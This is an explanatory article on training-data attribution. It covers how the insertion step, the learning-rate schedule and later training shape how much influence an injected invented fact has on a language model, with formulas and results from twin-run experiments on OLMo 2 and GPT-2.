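# Injection timing, learning-rate schedules and recency bias in training-data attribution

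## Injected facts, attribution scores and the learning-rate schedule

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a given output of a trained model. If a language model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", an attribution method gives every document in the training data a score, and the documents with the highest scores are the most likely sources of the answer. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) mentions that such scores could inform copyright disputes and payments to data owners. Developers could also use them to trace a wrong answer back to bad training text.

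Researchers often test attribution methods with invented facts. They add a document stating such a fact to the training data, train the model, query it about the fact and check whether the method ranks that document first. The result depends on the quality of the method, but also on when in training the fact appeared, how large the model's updates were at that point and how much training followed. A tester who ignores timing can mistake a flaw in the score for a property of the model, or the reverse.

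### How a language model trains

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. For each weight, the gradient of the loss indicates how strongly a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Each adjustment is called an update, or step, and the optimizer computes it from a batch of text sequences that the model processes together. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

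*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) describes a small run in which a model with 124 million weights trained for 9,536 updates, each on a batch of 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That adds up to about 2.5 billion tokens, the size of the training corpus, so the run went through the corpus once. Wang and colleagues point out that large language models often train in a single pass because their datasets are so big. Each document then contributes its gradient to only one update, and every later update acts on weights that the document has already changed.

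The learning rate scales the size of each update. According to *Learning Rate Scheduling*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, training diverges if the rate is too high, and takes too long or ends in a poor result if it is too low. Developers rarely keep the rate constant. They follow a learning-rate schedule, a rule for changing the rate during training, usually with a short warm-up and a long decay. Developers use warm-up because the weights start out random, so the first update directions may be meaningless and large steps in those directions may do no good, according to Dive into Deep Learning. *Learning rate scheduling*, a page in the documentation of the software library Flax, describes a common schedule in which the rate rises linearly and then falls along a cosine curve. Speck and Shepard used this type of schedule, with a rate that rose to 0.0006 over 200 updates and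 then fell to 0.00006 by the end of the run.

### What an attribution score estimates

The most direct way to measure what one example contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, notes that this can mean repeating all of training for a single example. Most methods therefore estimate the contribution, called the example's influence. The survey divides the methods into retraining-based ones, which train many models on different subsets of the data, and gradient-based ones, which compare the gradient of a training example with that of the test question.

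Training on a document moves the model's weights in some direction. The gradient comparison shows whether moving them in that direction also lowers the loss on the question. If it does, the document probably helped the model answer it.

Gradient-based methods use information from different points in the training run. A final-checkpoint score uses only gradients at the finished model's weights, while a checkpoint-summed score, such as TracIn, adds up gradient similarities from several saved checkpoints. Other methods trace the exact sequence of batches and the changes in the weights, an approach that *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines. This choice determines whether a score can reflect timing. Wang and colleagues observe that influence functions, a widely used family of final-checkpoint scores, give two identical copies of a document the same score wherever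 they appeared in the training order, even though the copies may have had quite different effects on the finished model. For this reason, a line of work described in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) attributes influence to one occurrence of an example, at one particular update, rather than to the example in general.

### Why testers invent facts

Real facts make poor test cases because many documents may state the same fact, and nobody can say which of them taught it to the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Marie Curie's birthplace, which may appear in dozens of differently worded articles. An invented fact can only come from the documents that the tester wrote. Yu and colleagues teach a model new functions that always return the same value, and arbitrary rules that send objects with a certain attribute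 to a queue named Birch or Cedar. They then check whether an attribution method recovers the documents that state each function or rule.

The injected fact has to be absent from the rest of the corpus, so Speck and Shepard searched their training data for the made-up name "Gizmo Harrington" and found no occurrence. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) insert book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data after deleting the training documents that match an insertion.

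Insertion also lets the tester choose the number of copies of a fact and the insertion step, meaning the update at which the model trains on it. Both are hard to establish for ordinary text. Wei and colleagues also decide at random which texts to insert and how often. In an ordinary corpus, it is difficult to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it appeared many times. Random assignment separates the two explanations because simple and difficult sentences then have the same chance of being repeated often.

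All this establishes where a fact came from, but not how much the document influenced the finished model. As *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) puts it, "known provenance is not itself causal ground truth." If later training has completely erased an injected fact, a faithful score for the document would be close to zero, and a test that only checks whether the document ranks first would count that score as a failure. A model may also guess an invented answer partly from general patterns in the language, in which case the injected document deserves only part of the credit.

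### One invented fact in a training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, with the optimizer and learning-rate schedule in their saved states. They replaced part of one batch with a passage containing fictional facts. One such passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, the "Zorgon-Calidus government", and states that Mars underwent political reform "under Zorgon's leadership". To measure what the model had learned, they gave it the beginning of a sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to the missing phrase. Some of these test sentences repeat the passage word for word. Others paraphrase it, so a model that has stored only the wording does worse on them.

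Before the insertion step, the model is unlikely to give Zorgon a higher probability than other names. The probability of the phrase jumps after the update, but it peaks some steps later because the optimizer has momentum. Each update mixes the newest gradient with those of recent batches, so the passage keeps contributing for some steps. The immediate effect is the improvement in the model's prediction of the fact just after training on it.

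The batches after the injection contain nothing about the government of Mars, and each one shifts the same weights to fit other text. This undoes part of the change that made "Zorgon" likely, so its probability falls. The surviving fraction is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later checkpoint. A single exposure may not make the model produce the answer even at the peak, because a large gain on a tiny probability can leave the probability small. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model comes to state a fact once the gains from repeated encounters have accumulated faster than forgetting removes them.

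Some of the change in this probability is unrelated to the passage. As training continues, the model gets better at prose about governments in general, and that alone may make the missing phrase more or less likely. Testers can account for this with a twin run, a second training run that is identical except that it omits the injected text. Speck and Shepard built such pairs and confirmed that the weights of both runs matched exactly up to the update before the insertion. Any later difference between the runs comes from the one sequence that the testers changed.

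### Recency effect and recency bias

Suppose a run has 10,000 updates, and a tester inserts one invented fact at update 1,000 and another at update 9,000. For each fact, the tester trains an otherwise identical run without it and measures how much worse the finished model predicts the answer. This difference is the fact's true influence. The attribution method also gives each fact a score. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

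| Outcome | True influence, early fact | True influence, late fact | Score, early fact | Score, late fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency effect, faithful score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No recency effect, recency bias | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Recency effect, exaggerated by recency bias | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Recency effect that the score misses | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A recency effect is a real tendency of the finished model to be influenced more by late examples, and a good score should reproduce it. A recency bias is an error in which the score credits late examples with more influence than they had. The faithful score and the purely biased score in the table give the same numbers, 1 and 3, so only the twin runs can distinguish them. A tester should therefore not "correct" a score merely because it ranks late examples higher, since this would spoil a score that was right. Early examples can also have the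 larger influence, or a score can wrongly favour them, and the twin runs can distinguish these cases too.

Without the early fact, the late fact's score of 3 could reflect a true influence of 3 or of 2, and there is nothing to compare it with. Any test that inserts everything late has this problem, and such tests are common because they take little compute. Yu and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on their invented functions and rules, continuing its training on a small special dataset. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which finished, publicly available models are trained further on fabricated encyclopedia articles. Both designs can show whether a method picks out the right document among documents seen at about the same point in training. Yu and colleagues vary the number of facts, the number of documents per fact and the presence of misleading lookalikes, but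 not the insertion step.

Suppose a document's score is just the number of the update at which the model trained on it. This score is useless for attribution, but it appears to work when the candidates include the whole pretraining corpus, because it ranks the late injected documents at the top. If all candidates come from the same late stage, a recency bias in a more sensible score raises them all by about the same amount, so the ranking hardly changes and the bias stays hidden. Exposing the bias requires inserting documents at different points in training and measuring the actual effect of each insertion. Wei and colleagues provide part of this with six models that received their inserted texts in different phases of pretraining.

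### Why timing, learning rate and later training move together

Inserting facts both early and late in an ordinary run does not show why a late fact has more or less influence than an early one. On Speck and Shepard's schedule, a fact inserted at update 200 is trained at the peak learning rate of 0.0006, with 9,336 updates still to come. Halfway through the decay, at update 4,868, the rate is 0.00033 and 4,668 updates remain. A fact in the final batch is trained at 0.00006, with no updates after it. After warm-up, a later insertion always means a lower learning rate and less training afterwards. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, call the two "perfectly collinear", meaning that the model also saw late documents at a low rate.

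A higher learning rate at insertion makes the immediate effect larger, but more training afterwards leaves more opportunity to overwrite it, so the net effect depends on the schedule. The number of remaining updates is a crude measure of that opportunity because late updates are small. A better measure is the remaining learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates of all updates after the insertion step.

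A fact inserted early in training reaches a model that has learned less than a later one, and if the developers change the data mixture during the run, the surrounding data differs too. Banaei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a document's place in the data mixture from that of the learning rate. Experimenters can separate some of these factors. Chang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the same constant learning rate at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, which removes the schedule but leaves the differences between the models. Fine-tuning also changes how the learning rate relates to the insertion step, but in a less controlled way. It starts its own schedule, so a fact introduced after pretraining may be trained at a higher learning rate than any fact in the last stretch of pretraining.

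Anyone running or judging an injection test first has to define an example's true influence and choose the checkpoint at which to measure it, because otherwise no score can be called right or wrong. The next questions are how much of an injected text the model retains through later training, and how much of the forgetting the learning-rate schedule could have predicted. With those answers, the tester can check whether a score favours late or early examples more than the model itself does and, if so, whether a method that accounts for when the model saw each example does better. Two further questions are what late insertions can reveal about facts the model learned early in pretraining, and how to choose insertion steps, learning rates and twin runs so that a single test separates the model's behaviour from the score's error.

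## Defining the influence a timing test should measure

Researchers have defined a document's true influence in several ways. Suppose a model trained on the passage about the Zorgon-Calidus government at update 1,000 of 10,000. A tester could delete the passage from the corpus and train a new model, or do this for many random orderings of the corpus and average the results. The tester could instead repeat the original run batch for batch, leaving the passage out of update 1,000 only. The tester could also train the finished model on the passage once more. These measurements are all useful, but they can differ widely, so a score that estimates one of them well may look wrong when compared with another.

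### Four definitions of one document's influence

Ordinary leave-one-out influence is the change in the loss on a test question when a developer removes one example from the training set and retrains. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define it using the weights with the lowest average loss on each dataset, so the definition does not depend on training order. Wang and colleagues note that when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training runs to convergence, every ordering of the data ends at the same weights, so an example's position cannot matter. A language model's loss is not convex, and a single pass over the corpus does not train the model to convergence.

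A developer deciding whether to keep a document for the next training run, which will shuffle the data differently, needs an average over data orders. Wang and colleagues call this the expected leave-one-out influence and also average over starting weights. Bae and colleagues average over the choice of batches because the effect on any single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses a similar expected effect, which remains meaningful even if training stops before the model converges. However, an average doesn't show how a document's influence depends on when it appears in training. A document that would matter a great deal at the end and hardly at all at the start receives a single number somewhere in between.

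Trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence takes into account the step at which an example was inserted. A twin run measures it by leaving the example out of the one update that used it. The influence is the twin's loss on the test question minus the original model's loss, so a positive value means that the example helped. If an ordinary text fills the vacant slot, the difference also includes that text's effect, which should be negligible for a question about an invented government.

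The idea goes back to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), who used it in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find harmful training examples without retraining. They called it SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic optimizer that subtracts the learning rate times the batch gradient from the weights. Their version differs from that of Wang and colleagues in two ways. It is a difference in weights, which Hara and colleagues then convert into an approximate change in loss, and its altered run drops the example every time it comes up rather than at one chosen update. The altered runs are the same if the model reads the corpus once, but not if it makes several passes. SGD-influence has a value after every update, so a tester has to name the checkpoint as well as the insertion step. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) builds on this property to estimate influence within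 arbitrary windows of training.

Estimating the effect of one extra training step takes much less compute. *TAROT* (2024) defines the per-step influence of an example as the reduction in a target example's loss when the model takes one update on that example alone. The estimate is the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients, which is large when the gradients point in similar directions. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) uses the same approximation to choose training data. Applied to the finished model, the estimate predicts whether more training on a document would help. It doesn't depend on when the model first saw the document, so two identical copies seen at different times get the same value.

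Adding up these one-step effects over the whole run gives another quantity, which TracIn aims to estimate. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes TracIn as assigning contributions based on the "actual work done during the training process". Suppose a fact lowers the test loss by 2 at insertion and later training erases the gain. The work done is 2, while the influence on the finished model is zero. Both numbers are correct, but only the second should match a twin run evaluated at the end of training.

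### A formula for the effect of one update

Hara and colleagues derived a formula that estimates trajectory-specific influence from a single run, and Wang and colleagues reach the same expression by a slightly different route. Count updates from the insertion, so that the model trains on the document at update 0 and n further updates follow. Let η₀ be the learning rate at insertion and η₁ to ηₙ the later learning rates. Let g be the gradient of the document's loss at insertion, and q the gradient of the test question's loss at the finished model's weights. The optimizer is plain stochastic gradient descent, and each update subtracts the learning rate times the summed gradients of the batch. (If the software averages over the batch instead, the result shrinks by the batch size.)

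In the original run, the document's share of update 0 is to subtract η₀g from the weights. The altered run skips this, so its weights afterwards differ from the original ones by

d₁ = η₀ g.

This first step is exact. At update 1 both runs process the same batch, but from slightly different weights, so they compute slightly different gradients. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If H₁ is the Hessian of the loss on this batch, the two gradients differ by about H₁d₁. Each run subtracts η₁ times its own gradient, and the gap between them becomes

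d₂ ≈ d₁ − η₁H₁d₁ = (I − η₁H₁) d₁,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Every later update multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind. After the last one, the gap is

(I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − η₂H₂)(I − η₁H₁) η₀ g.

For a small gap, the change in the loss on the test question is the dot product of the gap with q. Moving η₀ to the front gives the formula:

influence ≈ η₀ × q · [(I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − η₁H₁)] g.

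The learning rate η₀ scales the change the document makes to the weights, and g gives the direction of that change and part of its size. The product in square brackets describes how later training alters the change. The test gradient q then picks out the part of the remaining change that matters for the question. If the model has only one weight, the curvature is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each later update multiplies the change by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so 51 percent of it remains after three updates.

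The gap shrinks because later batches pull both runs towards the same low point of the loss. The runs converge quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and stay apart in flat directions. Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian using the gradients of the individual examples in each batch, which relates curvature to the content of those examples. On this approximation, a later example shrinks the gap most when its gradient aligns with the gap. In their example, an early document about quantum computing loses more of its influence if many similar documents follow than if the topic rarely comes up again.

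A document's influence can therefore fall to zero either because the model has forgotten the content or because it has learned the same content from other documents, in which case both runs answer the question equally well. Using an invented fact that appears only once largely rules out the second explanation.

### One direction in the weights

The formula becomes easy to compute if g and q both point along a single direction and the loss has the same curvature h along that direction throughout training. The matrices then become ordinary numbers, and the influence is proportional to

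η₀ (1 − η₁h)(1 − η₂h) ⋯ (1 − ηₙh).

When each ηh is small, 1 − ηh is close to exp(−ηh), so the product is approximately a single exponential. The influence is then proportional to the learning rate at insertion multiplied by exp(−h × sum of the remaining learning rates). The exponential is the surviving fraction in this simple model.

Two learning-rate schedules illustrate how this applies to timing. Let u be the fraction of training that remains after the insertion, so u is near 1 for an insertion at the start of the run and near 0 for one at the end. Let a be the product of the curvature, the peak learning rate and the total number of updates. If a is large, training at the peak rate throughout the run would overwrite this direction many times.

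Consider a fact injected with a fraction u of training remaining. At a constant learning rate, the learning rate summed over the remaining steps is proportional to u, so the fact's influence is proportional to exp(−au). If the rate instead falls linearly from its peak to zero over training, the fact enters at u times the peak rate. The remaining sum is then the area of a triangle whose base and height are both proportional to u, so it is proportional to u²/2, and the influence is proportional to u exp(−au²/2).

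The table gives the results for a = 4 in units of the peak learning rate. The last column is the linear-decay result divided by the learning rate at insertion.

| Training remaining | Constant rate | Linear decay | Linear decay, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early fact) | 0.027 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 (middle fact) | 0.135 | 0.303 | 0.607 |
| 0.1 (late fact) | 0.670 | 0.098 | 0.980 |

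At the constant rate, the late fact has about 25 times as much influence as the early one. Under linear decay, it has the least influence of the three. It keeps 98 percent of its immediate effect, but that effect was small because the fact was injected at a tenth of the peak learning rate. A score that ranks late facts highest would be correct for the first run and wrong for the second, even though the facts, the curvature and the number of updates are the same.

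The linear-decay curve peaks at u = 1/√a, where its derivative, exp(−au²/2) × (1 − au²), equals zero. There, the gain from a higher learning rate balances the loss from more overwriting. For a = 4 the peak lies halfway through training, and for a = 100 it lies a tenth of the run before the end. If a is less than 1, the balance point would fall before the start of training, so the earliest fact has the most influence.

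Curvature can therefore reverse the ranking under the same schedule. With linear decay and a = 100, the late fact scores 0.061 and the middle fact about 0.000002. A real document's gradient has components along many directions, each with its own curvature. Bae and colleagues find the same exponential for each direction when they treat curvature as stable over a stretch of training. Later training removes the effect of the high-curvature components and retains that of the low-curvature ones. A document's total influence is the sum of many such curves, some peaking early and others late, so a tester cannot tell from the schedule alone whether late facts will have more influence.

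Several of these simplifications matter in practice. The calculation gives every insertion a gradient of the same size, whereas Wang and colleagues observed large, unstable gradients in roughly the first 2,000 updates of a language-model run. They attribute the earliest documents' lasting high influence to these gradients, although those documents lose much of their influence later. Curvature also changes during training, and it can be negative, so that an update widens the gap between the runs. Real schedules usually begin with a warm-up, and many stop above zero. Speck and Shepard's schedule ends at a tenth of its peak, so even a fact in their last batch produces a noticeable update.

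The last column of the table matters for reading published results. Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of training batches on Pythia-410M, a small language model that they trained on 1 percent of a text collection called the Pile. Influence was very high at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and then higher the later the batch came. To compare batches fairly, they had divided each batch's score by its learning rate. This removes the effect of the shrinking step size and leaves the gradient and how much of its effect survives later training. The same adjustment moves the late fact in the table from least influential to most influential. The adjusted score suits a researcher studying retention separately from step size, but a tester who wants to know how much a document changed the finished model needs the unadjusted one.

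### When a score can ignore position

Influence functions score a document as q · H⁻¹g, where g is the document's gradient and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian of the whole training loss. Every term is evaluated at the final weights, and none depends on the update at which the document appeared, so identical documents get identical scores.

The equal scores are correct if the loss is strongly convex and training converges. Wang and colleagues identify a second case by imagining that a document is added to a randomly chosen batch and averaging the unrolled formula over all the possible batches. This average approaches the influence function as the run gets longer if the weights and the Hessian stay close to their final values throughout training and the learning rate is constant.

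The one-direction model shows why. Averaging exp(−au) over all positions gives (1 − exp(−a))/a, which is close to 1/a when a is large, and the inverse Hessian reduces to 1/a along a single direction. For a = 4, an influence function would give all three facts a score of 0.25. The true average over all positions is 0.245, so the score is nearly right for a document whose position is unknown, but it is about nine times too high for the early fact and less than half the correct value for the late one.

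In this model, the agreement does not require a constant learning rate. Under linear decay, the average is (1 − exp(−a/2))/a, which also approaches 1/a. With enough training, the schedule mainly redistributes influence among positions and leaves the total almost unchanged. An influence function can therefore suit questions about a whole corpus and still fail a test that varies the insertion step.

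Training in separate stages causes a further problem. Bae and colleagues consider a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. Influence functions that combine the datasets assume that the final weights are optimal for both, which may be false if the model has partly forgotten the first. The method Bae and colleagues propose divides training into segments. It gives a document from the first stage an average effect for that stage, then reduces that effect according to the learning rate and curvature of the second. The estimate therefore depends on the stage in which the document appeared, but not on the exact step.

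### How accurate the formula is

The formula assumes that the gradient changes linearly with the weights, which adds a little error at each later update. Hara and colleagues proved a bound on this error for non-convex losses, the type that neural networks have, but the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of updates, so it guarantees little for a long run. Wang and colleagues found a bound that does not depend on the length of the run, but it requires the curvature to fall during training and the learning rate to have a small peak and decay in a particular way. Under their schedule, the learning rates over the entire run add up to no more than a fixed amount, however many updates there are. Training for longer without lowering the learning rate to match would not meet this condition.

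*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measures the actual error by retraining small models without individual examples. It uses a version of the formula adapted to AdamW, the optimizer that most modern models use. For a simple image classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and true influence (1 means identical rankings) was 0.786 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.205 at 0.001. The estimates were also better for examples nearer the end of training, since errors had fewer updates in which to build up. In a timing test, then, the formula is least reliable for facts that the model saw early and at a high learning rate. If the formula and a twin run disagree about such a fact, the twin run is more trustworthy.

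A document's influence also depends on the optimizer. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's update individually. Leaving out a document therefore changes these averages as well as the weights, which the formula for plain stochastic gradient descent ignores. When the researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the plain formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.372 with the true influence, compared with 0.734 for the formula adapted to AdamW. A twin run avoids the problem because it uses the real optimizer.

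### Choices to make before the test

For a timing test on one finished model, the appropriate target is the trajectory-specific influence at a named checkpoint. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that even the random seed can change an example's influence significantly, so a single measurement is weak evidence about timing in general. Averaging over several facts and seeds at a fixed insertion step smooths out the peculiarities of one run without mixing early and late insertions, as an average over all data orders would. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* defines a similar average, which it calls "slot-level influence".

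Testers who insert several copies of a fact must also decide whether to remove one copy or all of them. Removing one of ten copies may change almost nothing because the model can still learn the fact from the other nine. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of the individual effects. Removing all the copies measures the influence of the fact, but if they are spread over the run, it does not show which insertion step mattered. Removing only one measures what that copy added to the others.

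The choice of performance measure can also change the result. If a document raises the probability of "Zorgon" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the loss on that answer falls by 4.6. It falls by the same amount when the probability rises from 1 percent to 100 percent, although only the second change would make the model give the answer reliably. Early and late facts may start from different baseline probabilities, so a timing curve based on loss can differ from one based on probability. The formula works with either measure if q is that measure's gradient, but twin-run results and attribution scores have to use the same measure.

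Finally, the tester has to decide what happens to the later training data. In ordinary pretraining the corpus is fixed, so the runs with and without the example read the same later batches. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the results of its own actions, removing one example can change the data the model collects next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes replaying the recorded data from letting the altered model collect new data, and gives an example in which an observation's influence is positive under one procedure and negative under the other.

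## Measuring how much of an injected text survives later training

To calculate a surviving fraction, a tester compares a run with its twin twice, once as soon as possible after the insertion step and again at a later checkpoint. If the twin's loss on the passage is 3.00 and the original model's is 2.90 shortly after the insertion, and the two losses are 2.50 and 2.48 at the end of training, then the effect has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02 and the surviving fraction is 20 percent. The original model's loss on the passage fell from 2.90 to 2.48 over the same period, so a tester who watched only that model might have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

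These losses use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. An effect of 0.02 nats per token means that the model gives each token, on average, a probability about 2 percent higher than the twin does. That difference is negligible for one token, but over a 1,000-token document it adds up to 20 nats, which makes the whole document several hundred million times more probable under the model than under the twin.

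Developers usually save a checkpoint only every few hundred or few thousand updates, so the model has already forgotten some of the injected text by the first measurement. That measurement understates the text's immediate effect, which makes the surviving fraction look too large. The fraction is also unreliable for a single text, because it can be huge or negative when the immediate effect is close to zero. It is safer to average the effects over many texts and then divide the average later effect by the average immediate effect.

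A twin run is sometimes not enough as a baseline. To save compute, testers often insert thousands of texts into one run, which then differs from its twin in all of them. Some of the other texts may help the model predict the one under study, particularly if they cover the same subject. To correct for this, testers can set aside a comparable text that neither run trains on, measure how much the model's predictions of it differ between the two runs, and subtract that difference from the one measured for the inserted text. Econometricians call this method difference-in-differences. As a check, the effect measured at any checkpoint before the insertion step should be zero.

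### Thousands of documents in one 50-billion-token run

Banaei and colleagues applied this method to OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the model goes through a "mid-training" stage of 50 billion more tokens and 23,852 updates. The learning rate starts at about 0.000074 and falls linearly to zero. The institute had published a run of this stage and everything needed to reconstruct its data order, so the researchers used that run as the twin and trained only one new run. The new run used the same data in the same order, except that about 0.2 percent of the 4,096-token chunks contained inserted documents.

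The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. The researchers inserted one at random and held out the other. The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. For these, they had searched all 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data and removed candidates that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it.

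Leaving out the held-out partners would have roughly doubled the estimated effect over the whole main sample. ArXiv papers made up about 90 percent of the inserted tokens, and the new run predicted arXiv papers that neither run had seen better than the twin did, by 0.0421 nats per token. Its advantage over the twin was only 0.0232 nats per token larger on inserted arXiv papers than on their held-out partners. Part of the shift in unseen papers may come from differences in hardware and software between the two runs, but comparing with the partners removes that on average too.

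At the end of the stage, inserted documents had an average advantage of 0.0221 nats per token over their partners. The advantage depended little on when a document was inserted. For insertions in the first 90 percent of the run, it rose by 0.00036 nats for every 1,000 updates later that the document was inserted. Someone with only the final checkpoint would probably infer that the model forgets almost nothing, since a document followed by more than 20,000 updates did nearly as well as one followed by a few thousand.

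Banaei and colleagues then scored the same documents at checkpoints 1,000 updates apart and aligned each document's scores to its insertion step. The immediate effect and the surviving fraction both varied greatly with insertion timing, in opposite directions. The last column of the table gives their product.

| Document inserted | Immediate effect, nats per token | Surviving fraction | Effect left at the end |
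|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

Early documents had an immediate effect 3.9 times as large as late ones, because the learning rate was higher when the model trained on them. But the share of that effect that survived was 3.9 times smaller, because more training followed. The final checkpoint alone is not enough to distinguish this run from one in which every document gained 0.0178 nats and none of that gain was lost.

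The cancellation is less exact in the middle of the run. The average effect over all insertion steps, 0.0221, is higher than the figure for either group in the table, so documents inserted in the middle must have had a larger effect at the end of training. The upward slope is consistent with this. It amounts to a rise of almost 0.008 nats across the first 21,500 updates, about a third of the average effect, and leaves out the last tenth of the run, when the learning rate was close to zero and a document could hardly change the model.

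At the last checkpoint before a document's insertion step, the measured effect was within 0.0011 nats of zero for every group, whereas the smallest immediate effect was about 20 times that. The researchers had not planned this test, but its result makes it unlikely that the inserted documents were easier than their partners or that the two runs had drifted apart in a way that favoured them.

The first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after each insertion, so the surviving fractions in the table are upper bounds. The overestimate is probably larger for the early documents, because the high learning rate then would have overwritten more of them before the first measurement. If so, the true surviving fraction varies even more with timing than the table shows.

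When the researchers grouped documents by the number of updates since insertion, the effect had fallen to 68 percent of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. This curve doesn't describe forgetting in general, because only documents inserted in the first half of the run could have 12,000 updates after them. The later part of the curve therefore describes documents that the model trained on, and partly overwrote, at high learning rates.

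Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation is specific to this learning-rate schedule. The early and late results match because the learning rate happened to fall at about the pace needed to offset the extra forgetting of early documents. At a constant rate, late documents would probably have had the larger effect, as they do in the one-direction calculation. The match was also measured in a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the researchers do not claim it holds for other models or longer runs.

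The advantage of an inserted document over its held-out partner also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats, larger than its mean. In about 15 percent of pairs, the held-out document gained more. One such document is therefore not enough to estimate a surviving fraction. Repeating a document makes the effect much easier to see. For arXiv papers, the final effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats for one copy to 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for thirty-two. The spacing of the copies mattered little. Four copies packed into 1 percent of the run left an effect of 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies without that restriction, although the packed group had only 60 pairs.

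The form of the text used to measure the effect matters more. The researchers inserted some papers as LaTeX source and tested the model on text extracted from the PDFs. The effect on the PDF text was about 35 percent of the effect on the LaTeX, with a margin of error from 10 to 53 percent. A tester who measures the immediate effect on the inserted wording but the later effect on a paraphrase would mistake part of this difference for forgetting.

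An injected text's effect can also increase during later training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. After training on example answers, the average effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats, 70 percent of its earlier value. It rose to 0.0199 after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others, and was 0.0196 after reinforcement learning. The average effect therefore largely survived, but which documents produced it changed, with a correlation of only 0.32 between a document's effects before and after post-training.

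### One passage in a small model

A run with thousands of insertions estimates their joint effect, so it cannot show the exact effect of adding one document and changing nothing else. Speck and Shepard tested this directly with 32 complete training runs of the 124-million-weight GPT-2, four versions for each of eight random seeds. In three of the versions, one of the 256 sequences in the batch at update 200 contained a 194-token passage. One passage was about the invented Gizmo Harrington, one was about Jimmie Nicol, whom the corpus mentions four times, and one was a string of random characters. The fourth version, the twin, had no insertion. Update 200 was near the start of training, at the peak learning rate.

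Speck and Shepard placed the 194-token passage inside a 1,024-token text that was otherwise the same in every inserted run, and replaced a whole training sequence with it. An inserted run therefore differs from its twin in the entire sequence, while the Harrington and Nicol runs differ from each other only in the passage. To isolate the effect of the passage, Speck and Shepard compared these two runs and measured how much better the run that had read a passage predicted it than the run that had read the other one.

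Fifty updates after the insertion, the run trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better by 0.0389 nats, and the run trained on the Nicol passage predicted that one better by 0.0437 nats. Both advantages appeared in all eight seeds. At the end of training, the advantages were 0.0095 nats for Harrington and −0.0093 nats for Nicol, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

How much forgetting this demonstrates depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would have detected 80 percent of the time. For the Harrington passage, it was 0.0249 nats at the end of training. The immediate effect was 1.6 times as large, so the test would probably have detected it if it had survived in full, but could not reliably detect anything below 64 percent of it. If 21 percent of the effect had survived, as it did for the early documents in OLMo 2,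 about 0.008 nats would have remained, far too little to detect with eight seeds. The estimated remaining effect for Harrington was 0.0095 nats, about 24 percent of the immediate effect.

For the Nicol passage, the minimum detectable effect was 0.0792 nats, almost twice the immediate effect, so the test would probably not have detected that effect even if the model had fully retained it. The paper's title, "Learned, Then Lost", is therefore well supported for the invented fact only in the sense that a substantial part of the gain disappeared.

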